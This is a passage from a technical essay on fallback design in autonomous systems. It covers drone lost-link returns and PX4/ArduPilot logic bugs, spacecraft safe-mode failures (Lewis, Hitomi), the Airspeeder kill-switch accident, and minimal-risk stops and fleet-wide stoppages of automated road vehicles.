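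A latched hold, which needs a separate release, is best when nobody knows what caused the failure. A loose connector, for example, may work again for a few seconds and let the failed check pass even though the fault remains. Before release, the monitor should repeat every check with new evidence and confirm that enough energy remains for the rest of the flight. An unlatched hold is usually enough for a brief, well-understood cause such as a gust of wind.

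A latch that only an operator can release cannot open while the radio link is down. The hold therefore needs a time limit and another fallback to follow it. The longest safe hold is

longest hold = (energy left − energy for the next fallback − reserve) / power used while holding

Suppose the delivery drone has 100 watt-hours left, uses 400 watts to hover, and needs 40 watt-hours to return and land. If the designer wants to keep 20 watt-hours in reserve, 40 remain for hovering, which is enough for 6 minutes. If landing on the spot takes 5 watt-hours, the drone can hover for about 11 minutes and land there with the same reserve. After the sixth minute, however, it can no longer return with its full reserve. The monitor should decide by then whether to return, which is the better choice, because a low-battery warning may come too late.

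A ship can carry fuel for weeks, but it drifts with the wind and current once its engines stop. Anchoring requires suitable water, and holding position under power requires working engines and reliable position data, so the best fallback state changes along the voyage. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. According to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026), the code has applied since 1 July but is not mandatory. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* gives 1 January 2032 as the planned start of a binding version. The code sets goals and calls for the same level of safety as on a conventional ship. An owner would presumably have to show that drifting, anchoring or holding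 position meets that standard wherever the ship might need that fallback.

### Safe mode on spacecraft

Spacecraft had an automatic hold, called safe mode, long before delivery drones existed. A spacecraft enters safe mode when its software detects a dangerous condition, such as low power, a loss of pointing or a computer fault. It switches off its science instruments and other nonessential loads, but still controls its temperature and orientation and keeps its radio receiver on. It turns its solar panels towards the Sun and listens for commands through an antenna that receives from almost any direction. Both tasks require much less precise pointing than an observation does.

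The spacecraft also has to respond if commands stop arriving. A command-loss timer restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs out, the software treats the receiver as failed and may switch to backup radio equipment, enter safe mode or do both. The timer also runs out if the receiver works but controllers send nothing, so it must be set longer than the longest planned gap between commands. If controllers send commands every seven days, a five-day timer would cause a false alarm every week.

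Recovery is usually slow. Ground controllers restore contact, download data about the fault and switch the systems back on in sequence, which can take hours or weeks. The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter stayed in safe mode from 26 August to 8 December 2009. It could wait that long because sunlight kept supplying power, whereas a hovering drone drains its battery.

Holding is sometimes the wrong response. The Cassini spacecraft had to fire its engine to enter orbit around Saturn, and a failure during the manoeuvre would have ruined most or all of the mission anyway. Its controllers could suppress safe mode for such operations.

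### Lewis, 1997

NASA's Lewis satellite, built by TRW, reached orbit on 23 August 1997, and controllers lost contact with it three days later. Its safe mode was supposed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground. The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) found that the safe mode was flawed and that the satellite was lost because controllers relied on it.

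In safe mode, the Lewis satellite used thrusters to keep its intermediate axis, the one neither hardest nor easiest to turn it about, pointed at the Sun. A single gyroscope measured rotation about the other two axes but not about this one. An object can spin steadily about the axis that is hardest to turn it about, but a spin about the intermediate axis becomes a tumble unless something keeps correcting it.

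The board reconstructed the loss as follows:

1. On 25 August, controllers found the satellite pointing about 28 degrees away from the Sun, with its battery 43% discharged. They put it into safe mode, saw that it was stable for four hours, and stopped work for the night without knowing the cause.
2. A small imbalance, perhaps between the thrusters, made the satellite spin about the axis that the gyroscope could not measure.
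3. The spin began to spread to the other axes, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to stop it.
4. A separate protection disabled the thrusters because they had fired for more than 0.225 seconds within 61.4 seconds. The backup processor took over with its own thrusters, and the same thing happened again.
5. With no thrusters to control it, the satellite turned until its solar panels were almost edge-on to the Sun. The battery was about 72% discharged when the controllers discovered the problem.

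At the last contact, the operators enabled the backup thrusters and ordered three short firings, but they addressed two of the commands wrongly, so only one took effect. The satellite re-entered the atmosphere on 28 September.

The designers assumed the thrusters would be balanced and that nobody needed to measure the spin about the Sun-pointing axis. Their simulation covered about twice the required 72 hours, but it left out any imbalance. It also placed the satellite in its planned final orbit, where the air is thinner than in the low orbit it was actually in. When engineers added an imbalance after the loss, the simulation closely reproduced what had happened.

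The backup could not help because it had the same flaw, which makes this a common-cause failure. The thruster cut-off made things worse by disabling the thrusters, which safe mode needed. Only a command from the ground could enable them again, but TRW had employed a single crew to save money, and that crew was off duty. The designers of a similar commercial satellite had found the instability by analysis and used several gyroscopes in its safe mode.

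### Hitomi, 2016

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke up on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. The Japanese space agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (JAXA, 2016) traces the loss to a false measurement of rotation. Hitomi calculated its orientation from gyroscopes and corrected their errors with a star tracker, a camera that recognises stars. After Hitomi turned towards a new target, the star tracker dropped out before it had finished the correction, which left an error of 21.7 degrees an hour in the measured rotation rate. The software used spinning wheels inside the satellite to counter a rotation that did not exist, and this set the satellite turning.

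The star tracker soon recovered, but by then its readings differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree, so the software rejected them. Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have revealed the error, but the designers had decided not to let it trigger safe hold because they wanted to avoid needless interruptions. The sensor measured accurately over only 20 degrees, and normal observations could take the satellite 30 degrees from the Sun. The check on the Sun's direction instead used the same faulty estimate it was supposed to test.

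A satellite that started out facing the Sun and turned at about 22 degrees an hour would pass the 30-degree limit in less than an hour and a half. Hitomi kept turning for about six hours. Meanwhile, its wheels stored more and more momentum. JAXA estimates that shortly after the last contact they reached their limit, which triggered safe hold.

The steps of the safe hold were sensible. The satellite would switch to backup sensors and a backup computer, use thrusters to stop its rotation, and find the Sun with the Sun sensor. It would then turn slowly, at 0.25 degrees a second, with its panels in sunlight until controllers sent commands. These steps did not rely on the faulty estimate, but they did rely on the thruster settings, which were wrong.

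Hitomi had extended a long boom after launch, which changed its mass distribution, so operators sent new thruster settings on 28 February. One program produced some of the values as negative numbers, and an operator at a support company had to enter them in a second program as positive ones. The operator was new to the task and did not know about the conversion. The programs were developers' tools without a manual. Nobody checked the result in the simulator, and JAXA sent the settings without noticing the omission.

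When safe hold fired the thrusters to slow the rotation, the wrong settings made them speed it up. JAXA calculates that the solar panels would break off at about 150 degrees a second, 600 times the speed planned for safe hold. No telemetry exists from the final half-hour, so this part of the account is a reconstruction. But JAXA's simulation with the wrong settings reached speeds high enough to break the satellite, and telescope observations later showed it in pieces.

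The wrong settings had been aboard for four weeks before safe hold used them. A fallback seldom runs, so a mistake in it can stay hidden until an emergency. The delivery drone's software check should therefore cover the fallback controller's settings as well as its code. After any change to them, the operator should simulate a complete recovery before the monitor permits another flight.

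## Hold, return, land or end the flight: fallbacks in drones

Like Hitomi's safe hold, a drone's fallbacks depend on stored values. If the delivery drone loses its radio link, it may have to get home without help, using a home position, a return altitude, a fence and a battery estimate. Any of these may have been right at takeoff but wrong by the time the link fails.

### From lost link to landing

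In PX4, the user sets how long the connection to the ground station may be down before the failsafe triggers. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists the possible responses as hold, return, land, disarm, terminate or do nothing. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that, by default, most failsafes first make the drone hold for a set number of seconds so that the user can notice the problem and override the response. After a lost link, this pause helps only if the pilot still has another connection, such as a separate hand controller.

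*RouthSearch* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes ArduPilot's return mode. The drone climbs if it is below its return altitude, flies to the home position, hovers there for a while and lands.

Suppose the delivery drone combines these steps, with a 10-second timeout and a 5-second hold. The link fails while the drone is flying away from home at 15 metres per second, and it is 1,500 metres from home when the timeout ends. It then holds for 5 seconds, climbs 20 metres at 2 metres per second in 10 seconds, and flies home at the same speed as before in 100 seconds. It hovers for 5 seconds and descends from 60 metres at 1 metre per second in 60 seconds, landing 190 seconds after the link failed. A headwind of 10 metres per second would triple the flight home to 300 seconds. If the drone drew 400 watts throughout, the headwind would raise the energy needed from 21 to 43 watt-hours.

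Each step relies on information that may be out of date:

| Step | What the drone relies on | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Return altitude | Someone has put up a crane on the route |
| Flight home | Home position | An operator has changed it, or the drone took off from a boat that has moved |
| Flight home | Fence | It leaves out a newly restricted area |
| Flight home | Battery estimate | It ignores the headwind or the battery's age |
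| Landing | Home position | A van has parked on the launch pad |

By default, PX4 also starts a return when the drone has just enough battery left to reach safety. If the estimate of the battery needed ignored a headwind, the return would start too late.

A wrong home position can defeat both the return function and the geofence. PX4's simple geofence is a cylinder around the home position. If that position is off by 200 metres, the returning drone flies to the wrong place and the fence shifts by the same distance, so it may not stop the drone. A fence drawn as a polygon on the map does not shift with the home position. The monitor could also compare the home position with the takeoff point and prompt the operator to confirm any large difference while the link still works.

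### When parts of the autopilot disagree

Even a correct new value can cause trouble if one part of the autopilot uses it and another keeps the old one. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this and other logic bugs in PX4 and ArduPilot, and found 105 that were previously unknown. Such bugs seldom crash the program, so ordinary bug-finding tools tend to miss them.

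The system first traces how each MAVLink command affects the rest of the code. A language model reads the traced code, proposes possible flaws, writes a test for each and runs it in a simulator. A second model reads the flight log to see whether the predicted misbehaviour occurred. The tracing made a large difference in a small trial on one flaw. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three attempts when it had only the relevant code, and in none when it had the full source files.

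The first model proposed 428 flaws. The system set aside 235 because testing them required particular hardware, such as a camera mount or a gripper. Of the 193 it tested, the log reader dismissed 46 and reported 147. Two human experts then rejected 40 of the 147 as false positives, often because the model had overlooked a safeguard elsewhere in the code. Merging two pairs of duplicates left 105:

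| Category | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of command inputs | 57 | PX4 accepts a circular fence with a negative radius, which can leave no permitted area at all |
| Departures from the MAVLink protocol | 11 | PX4 misreads a setting for leaving a loiter as a heading the drone must reach |
| Inconsistent state during flight | 29 | PX4 changes to hold mode but keeps flying to the next waypoint |
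| Safeguards not enforced | 8 | Some commands skip the geofence check |

The true number may be higher. In a separate trial, the log reader missed 6 of 25 logs that contained real flaws, so some of the 46 it dismissed may also have been real. However, Liang and colleagues do not report that the PX4 or ArduPilot developers have confirmed the flaws.

Several of the flaws affect fallbacks directly. The following cases are all in PX4, and the team demonstrated them only in simulation.

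PX4 checks a mission against the current fences before letting it run. If the operator later adds a no-fly zone across the route, for example around a fire, PX4 accepts the zone but does not reliably recheck the mission, so the drone can fly into the new zone. PX4 should repeat the check whenever the mission or a fence changes.

An operator can also move the home position during a flight, and PX4 does not consistently check the new position against the no-fly zones. A home position inside a no-fly zone may have no effect until the drone starts a return, perhaps after the link has failed and nobody can correct it. The autopilot should check the home position when someone changes it and again before each return. It also needs another landing place in case the home position fails the second check.

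The pause command should replace the next waypoint with a stopping point near the drone, but if two parts of the program act in the wrong order, the displayed mode changes to hold while the old waypoint remains the target. The drone then keeps flying towards whatever prompted the pause until the operator notices. The ground station should therefore report a hold only after the drone's measured speed has fallen. A monitor that triggers fallbacks by changing the autopilot's mode, as NASA's did, needs the same confirmation.

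Two no-fly zones with a narrow gap between them can trap a drone. If wind pushes it into the zone ahead, PX4 flies it backwards, which can carry it into the zone behind, and PX4 then flies it forwards again. A drone that backs out at 5 metres per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 3.6 metres to stop, or 9.6 metres if its position may be wrong by 6 metres. The autopilot could warn the operator about any gap narrower than that. It could also choose one escape path that stays clear of both zones, much as the Guardrails system on the F-16 tested one manoeuvre against all its limits.

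Changing the home altitude during a mission can stall it. Suppose a waypoint is 50 metres above a home altitude of 100 metres, so the drone flies to 150 metres above sea level. If the operator then corrects the home altitude to 110 metres, PX4 keeps steering the drone to 150 metres but checks whether it has reached 160. The drone may stay near the waypoint until a low battery triggers another fallback. Recalculating the target whenever the home altitude changes would prevent this.

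### Commands that arrive at the wrong moment

Many drones run a mission program on top of the autopilot, and the two programs' records of what the drone is doing can differ. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested for this problem in Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that their group had developed over eight years. They gave commands such as land and return at varying moments in 11,160 simulated flights, some with wind or poor satellite signals, and 77 of the flights ended in failure. The team grouped the failures into 11 types, three of which turned out to be false alarms.

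They tried six of the remaining types on a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again:

- The pilot ordered a landing during a hover. The drone started to descend, then broke off and flew to the next waypoint.
- The pilot tried to take control during takeoff, and the drone ignored the command.
- The mission program took control back during a landing. The drone switched rapidly between the two modes and nearly crashed before the pilot saved it. In simulation, it had also steered towards an old target.
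- The pilot ordered a return during takeoff, and the drone ignored this too.

The takeoff failure depended on timing. In simulation, the drone ignored every attempt to take control in the first second, 65% of attempts between one and five seconds, and none after that. The attempts failed while the drone was still in the mode it uses to start a takeoff. A tester who always waited ten seconds would have missed the fault. The program could store an early request and carry it out as soon as it can, or treat it as an order to land. Chambers and colleagues suggest landing if a return is ordered during takeoff. For the landing failure, the program should discard old targets before it takes control again.

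The developers had found only one of these failures in 18 months of ordinary testing, including hundreds of real flights. This is good evidence for varying the timing of commands during tests, though it comes from a single system.

The two failures that did not recur in the field both involved geofences, and Chambers and colleagues suspect that the simulator models fences poorly. Some of Liang and colleagues' cases may therefore not occur on a real drone. A mission that PX4 never rechecks is a fault in the program's logic, so a real drone would probably have it too. The oscillation between two zones also depends on wind and momentum, so it needs a flight test.

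Timeouts in the two programs can also conflict. Chambers and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which the mission program responds after 20 seconds without a signal and PX4 responds after 60. This gives the mission program 40 seconds to recover or change the mission before PX4 responds. But if the mission program's response is a 90-second flight to a landing site, PX4 could interrupt that flight and send the drone somewhere else. The designer should make PX4's timeout longer than the mission program's slowest response, or have the mission program notify PX4 that a fallback is under way.

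### Control settings that prevent a fallback from finishing

Hold, return and landing all use the same control loops, so bad settings in these loops can disable all three. A common type of loop, called PID, has three settings. They determine how strongly the drone responds to its present error (P), to the error accumulated over time (I) and to the rate at which the error is changing (D). In a simple model, the drone is stable only if all of these hold:

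P + *a*₁ > 0, D + *a*₂ > 0, I > 0

(P + *a*₁)(D + *a*₂) > I

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are constants of the vehicle. Under the last condition, whether one setting is safe depends on the other two. Suppose both constants are 0.5. With P = 0.1, I = 0.8 and D = 0.4, the left side is 0.54, which is less than 0.8, so the drone is unstable. Raising P to 0.5 makes the left side 0.9, so the same value of I is now safe.

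The real boundary differs from this model because of sensor noise, software details and the flight mode. Wang and colleagues therefore started from the formula and used simulated flights to find where the settings stop working. Across eight flight modes, an average of 92% of the settings they flagged were bad, and they missed about 15% of the bad ones.

They also found three faults in how the autopilots respond to bad settings. In ArduPilot's return mode, the drone starts to land only after it comes within a certain distance of home. With P = 0.1, I = 0.8 and D = 0.4 in the position controller, it circled home without coming close enough, and the program had no fallback for this. All three values were within the documented ranges, and the developers acknowledged the fault. In ArduPilot's brake mode, which should stop the drone as quickly as possible, a similar set of values kept the drone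 circling. That mode ignores the control sticks, so the pilot could not stop the drone with them. In PX4's hold mode, bad settings in the attitude controller made the drone crash.

The tests used deliberately bad settings in a simulator, so they do not show how often real users choose such settings. Ranking the fallbacks would not help, because the next fallback would use the same settings. The autopilot could reject changes that create dangerous combinations of settings, and keep a tested set that only the fallbacks use. A return also needs a time limit, as a hold does. If the delivery drone's flight home should take 100 seconds and it has not reached its landing radius after 150, it could load the tested settings and try again, then land where it is if that fails.

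### The Airspeeder's kill switch

Ending the flight has to work after everything else has failed. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a UK air accident report, describes a case where it didn't work. On 4 July 2019, an Australian company demonstrated a 95-kilogram, four-rotor racing drone to about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The pilot lost control about 65 seconds after takeoff, as the drone began a climbing turn.

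The designers had programmed the drone to level itself after losing its signal and keep its last throttle setting. It had been climbing, so it kept climbing. It had no satellite positioning or return function, so the only remaining fallback was a kill switch meant to stop the motors. The colleague in charge of the switch tried it, but it didn't work. The drone climbed for more than four minutes to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, without hurting anyone.

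The kill switch had its own battery and radio frequency, so a fault in the main radio should not have disabled it. But it could stop the motors only if a command got through. A relay supplied power to the flight controller and stayed closed until the switch opened it, so a lost signal or a flat battery in the switch left the motors running. The radio link was also one-way, so nobody could tell it had failed until they needed it.

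The team confirmed before takeoff that the kill switch worked. They tested the main radio's range by carrying the control box to the edges of the flying area, but they did not test the kill switch's range. They also did not test either radio's range with the box inside the drone's aluminium frame, which might have blocked the signal. After the crash, investigators found that the relay and a power lead had come off the kill switch's circuit board. Either fault would have disabled the switch, though the impact may have caused both.

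A working switch might not have protected the guests either. The safety plan assumed a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. At that speed, the drone would travel 22 metres forward while falling. The buffer zone was 45 metres wide, and the viewing platform was 30 metres beyond it. On the day, the drone reached 25 metres per second. At that speed, it would travel about 50 metres forward while falling from 20 metres, plus another 50 metres before the fall if the person with the switch took 2 seconds to react. It could then reach the platform, 75 metres away.

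One remedy is a relay that cuts power to the motors unless it keeps receiving a signal. The motors would then stop if the kill switch lost contact, but a brief radio fault could bring down a healthy drone. That is acceptable over an empty field with a wide buffer. Over a town, a loss of contact should first start a controlled landing, with the cut-off as a separate backup. Even with the sensors it had, the Airspeeder would probably have come down near the airfield if, once level, it had lowered its throttle to slightly less than it needed to hover.

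A two-way link would show the team before and during the flight whether the switch was still in contact. The test should cover the whole chain, from the operator's command to the motors stopping, with the drone secured to the ground at its greatest distance. A partial test could miss a flaw like the one Liang and colleagues found. PX4 accepts a mission step that forces the motors off, but loses the "force" instruction before carrying it out and treats the step as an ordinary request to disarm.

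The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), had approved the Goodwood flights the day before the accident without inspecting the drone. The investigators made 15 safety recommendations, including that the CAA require a detailed evaluation of onboard systems that protect against serious risks. The CAA reports that it has updated its risk assessment method in response.

The AAIB also summarises the European rules that took effect on 31 December 2020. Low-risk flights by drones under 25 kilograms need no authorisation. Riskier flights need authorisation based on a safety risk assessment, and those as risky as crewed aviation need a certified aircraft and a licensed pilot. A delivery flight over a town, out of the pilot's sight, would need at least an authorisation, so the operator's assessment should cover the whole lost-link sequence, including who can change the home position in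 flight and how far away the cut-off still works.

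## Stopping as a fallback on the road

Nearly every fallback for a road vehicle ends with the vehicle stopped. The usual reference for this is J3016, SAE International's standard on driving automation. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*). A user or the automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the whole driving task) may bring the vehicle to this state.

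Under J3016, a failure that affects driving triggers the fallback, and so does leaving the design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. Regulations use the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" for the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a stop.

The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is ambiguous. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the stop that would be reasonable for a given vehicle on a given road from the stop that its driving system achieves. A car that stops on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on has reached a minimal risk condition. If a software fault prevents the same car from using the shoulder and it stops in a traffic lane, the system may have done the best it could, but the stop is still not the reasonable one for that car on that road.

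### Where a car can stop

Safer stopping places usually demand more of the car, at a time when part of it may have failed:

| Stopping place | What the car needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | It may leave its lane on a bend, and traffic behind may hit it |
| In its lane | Brakes, steering and a reliable view of the lane | Traffic behind may hit it, and it blocks the lane |
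| On the shoulder | All of these, plus a view to the side and behind, and a long enough free shoulder | It has to cross traffic to get there and again to leave |
| Off the road | Almost everything that normal driving needs, possibly for several minutes | The fault may get worse on the way |

A car that brakes gently from 30 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, needs 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop. If it instead heads for an exit 2 kilometres away at 15 metres per second, it has to keep driving for more than two minutes.

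ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements and tests for the first two manoeuvres, which it calls the simplest types. J3016 is stricter about what counts as reaching a minimal risk condition. According to Brettin and colleagues, it gives stopping in lane as an example of "failure mitigation" instead. One manufacturer could therefore describe a stop in a traffic lane as a success while another describes the same stop as a failure.

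The best choice depends on what has failed, as it does for a drone. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately because it can no longer detect what is ahead.

### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while a driver stays available to take over. In the EU, it applies to vehicles that rely on a driver, and a separate regulation covers fully automated vehicles.

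The system must handle every situation while it is active, including failures, and the driver can override it at any time. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must be able to stop the car, according to the copy of the regulation hosted by MarkLines. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h.

The driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the manoeuvre begins, although a severe failure can start it sooner. The car then switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during the 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit, so the system has to keep driving competently for about half a kilometre after the request.

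### The new UN regulation on automated driving

A second UN regulation, provisionally numbered 185, covers automated driving systems more generally, including those in vehicles without a driver. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do so.

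The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on tests with a fixed pass mark. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must also have their safety management audited and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

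Amendments from May 2026 also replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The new term is more accurate because a car can reduce its risk without reaching the lowest possible risk.

The text specifies when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should stop fully and apply its parking brake. The example end states include stopping in lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking spot. These cover every place in the table above except the straight stop, so the manufacturer's safety case largely determines the choice.

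SAE proposed a firmer aim in its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). After leaving its design domain, a vehicle should try to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. The same standard would apply whether or not the vehicle has a user who can take over.

A companion draft is meant for countries, such as the United States, that do not use the UN's approval system. According to Consumer Reports' comments on the draft (2026), it requires vehicles to avoid unreasonably disrupting traffic and to reach a minimal risk condition where necessary. These duties can conflict, because a car that reaches a minimal risk condition by stopping in a busy lane disrupts traffic. If the text is adopted, each participating country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into national law (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

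### Stops that can cause a crash

The case for stopping is strong, but it assumes that the surrounding traffic can adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle, as Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Stopping Fails*. A slower car has more time to react and hits anything with less energy. A stationary car cannot drive into anyone, so it no longer needs its sensors or planner to avoid a collision.

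Brettin and colleagues examine a case in which stopping may not be safe. A remote operator is driving a car when the radio link fails, and the car brakes in a straight line. Several of them had earlier simulated this on a city street with another car behind. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the manoeuvre unsafe under their assumptions.

An autonomous car that brakes hard as a fallback can be hit from behind. If it is travelling at 50 km/h with another car one second behind, and the driver of that car takes 1.5 seconds to react, the driver needs a gap of 21 metres but has only 14, so the cars collide even if both brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the autonomous car brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind can stop in time, but the autonomous car then needs about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop, and must be able to steer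 and detect obstacles throughout.

The danger is greatest where the automated system already needed help. For example, a car may reach a construction site outside its design domain and call a remote operator to drive it through. If the link fails halfway, neither the operator nor the automated system can be relied on to bring the car to a safe stop.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car could still make a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. A dedicated onboard system would carry out the manoeuvre, so safety would no longer depend on a perfect radio link. This applies the Simplex principle to remote driving, with the operator as the primary controller and the dedicated system as the fallback. The ISO standard instead makes the manoeuvre a function of the automated driving system.

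The proposal limits where remote operators can help. Before they can help at a construction site, for example, engineers must build a fallback that can stop the vehicle safely among cones, workers and temporary lanes. Stopping there is easier than driving through, but engineers still have to solve it. The proposal rests on reasoning and a worked example, so its benefit on real roads is still unproven.

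### Stops that get in other people's way

A car can stop without a collision and still cause harm. Tandon and colleagues collected 11 reports of stops and other failures around people, mostly from news outlets, city agencies and a California State Assembly hearing. In March 2026, a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, reportedly blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a mass shooting. During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops in travel lanes that delayed buses and trams.

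The car's risk assessment may have been correct in each case, since the car was less likely to hit something after stopping. But stopping there delayed help for people waiting for an ambulance. A human driver would usually move aside for a siren or follow a police officer's directions.

Tandon and colleagues review several technologies that could help:

| Proposed remedy | Evidence or experience so far | Limitation |
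|---|---|---|
| Recognise traffic officers' gestures | One system was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds | Controlled conditions and a limited set of gestures |
| Follow spoken instructions | Datasets and models that link instructions to a scene and a path | Mostly simulated or constrained settings, and instructions can be ambiguous |
| Use digital data on roadworks and kerbs | Public data formats exist | Patchy coverage, and some kerb data change only once a quarter |
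| Let remote staff advise or drive | Companies already do both | Delays, lost connections and limited staff |

None of this evidence shows that a remedy would have prevented the reported stops. The team calls the 11 reports a small sample. The reports also omit the distance the cars drove, so they cannot show how often such stops happen.

Following gestures also raises the authority problem discussed earlier, because a police officer can't digitally sign a wave the way a dispatcher can sign an order to a drone, and anyone can put on a reflective jacket. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the car estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to give it. A designer could also limit how the car responds to an unverified gesture, for instance by allowing it to move slowly out of the way but not to go through a red light.

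Under draft guidance to the UN regulation (also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs), vehicles should be able to detect and respond to instructions from police and similar officials. Manufacturers could meet this expectation by using remote staff or by letting the official drive the car. Both are more practical today than making a car understand every gesture, but they take time and may delay an ambulance.

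### Leaving the stopped state

Kröger and Brettin (2026) argue in *Automated vehicles* that regulations describe how a car should reach a minimal risk condition but give little detail on how it should leave it. Under the EU's rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave only after a person on board, a remote operator or the vehicle's own checks confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. The rules do not specify what to do if the cause remains.

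The operator can then leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place. The right choice depends on the road. A driver who first sees a stationary car from 150 metres away reaches it in 4.9 seconds at 110 km/h and 10.8 seconds at 50 km/h, so there is a strong reason to move a car that has stopped in a motorway lane. But moving it is risky because the operator may lose the connection halfway, the faulty car may swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may expect it to stay still. A car on the shoulder can usually wait longer, and returning it to fast traffic may be riskier than leaving it there.

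Kröger and Brettin listed nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre. In two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they took five of these reasons and worked through what could happen next as a series of yes-or-no questions. In most cases the car could stop safely. Many sequences ended with a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective system. The exercise helps designers find cases they have missed, but without probabilities it can't show which option is safest.

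Proposals include more redundancy, better self-checks and a slow driving mode for damaged cars. Another option is to restrict the design domain to places where a stop would leave the car at an acceptable level of risk. A long tunnel without a shoulder might then be off limits, even to a car that could normally drive through it. This would remove some of the worst choices before the trip begins, but it could also rule out many useful routes.

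Moving again after a stop can be dangerous, as a Cruise accident in San Francisco showed on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to the US road safety regulator, the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

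Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, because it clears the lane. Here, the car had misjudged what it hit and where, and did not recognise that a person was underneath. Tandon and colleagues attribute the additional harm to a sudden stop, but the dragging happened because the car moved again. After a collision, a car should therefore stay still unless it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it. An unknown result should count as a failure, as it does before takeoff.

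### When a fleet stops together

One robotaxi stopped in a lane is usually a nuisance that other drivers can get around, but the risk changes when many stop at once. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each makes one 10-minute stop per 100 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, on average fewer than two cars are stopped at any moment. If a shared fault stops all 1,000 for 10 minutes once every 100 hours, the total stopping time is the same, but all the cars block the road at once. This is a common-cause failure, and a safety case based on one car at a time may not cover it.

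In 2023, about 10 robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood, according to a city filing cited by Tandon and colleagues. They could not move, and they blocked traffic in the narrow streets.

A larger case followed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so some cars waited and blocked already congested streets.

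Each request was reasonable on its own. The hazard came from sending so many to one limited group of people. As an illustration, suppose 70 remote staff each take 30 seconds to answer, so together they can handle 140 requests a minute:

| 1,000 cars in service | Requests a minute | Cars stopped and waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| Each drives an hour between requests | 17 | About 8 |
| Each drives 10 minutes between requests | 95 | About 48 |
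| Each drives 5 minutes between requests | 140, the staff's limit | About 300 |

Between the last two rows, the cars need help twice as often, but the number waiting increases sixfold, and each car's wait rises from 30 seconds to more than two minutes. A test with a single car would never show this, because staff would always answer at once.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, some of them in fast traffic. So many cars are unlikely to have failed independently on the same day, but the number alone does not show what they had in common. Clearing 100 cars would take 10 operators 50 minutes if each car took five minutes to check and move. A single command to restart them all would be quicker, but it would skip the individual checks that Kröger and Brettin consider essential. Some cars could still have the fault or have people standing in front of them.

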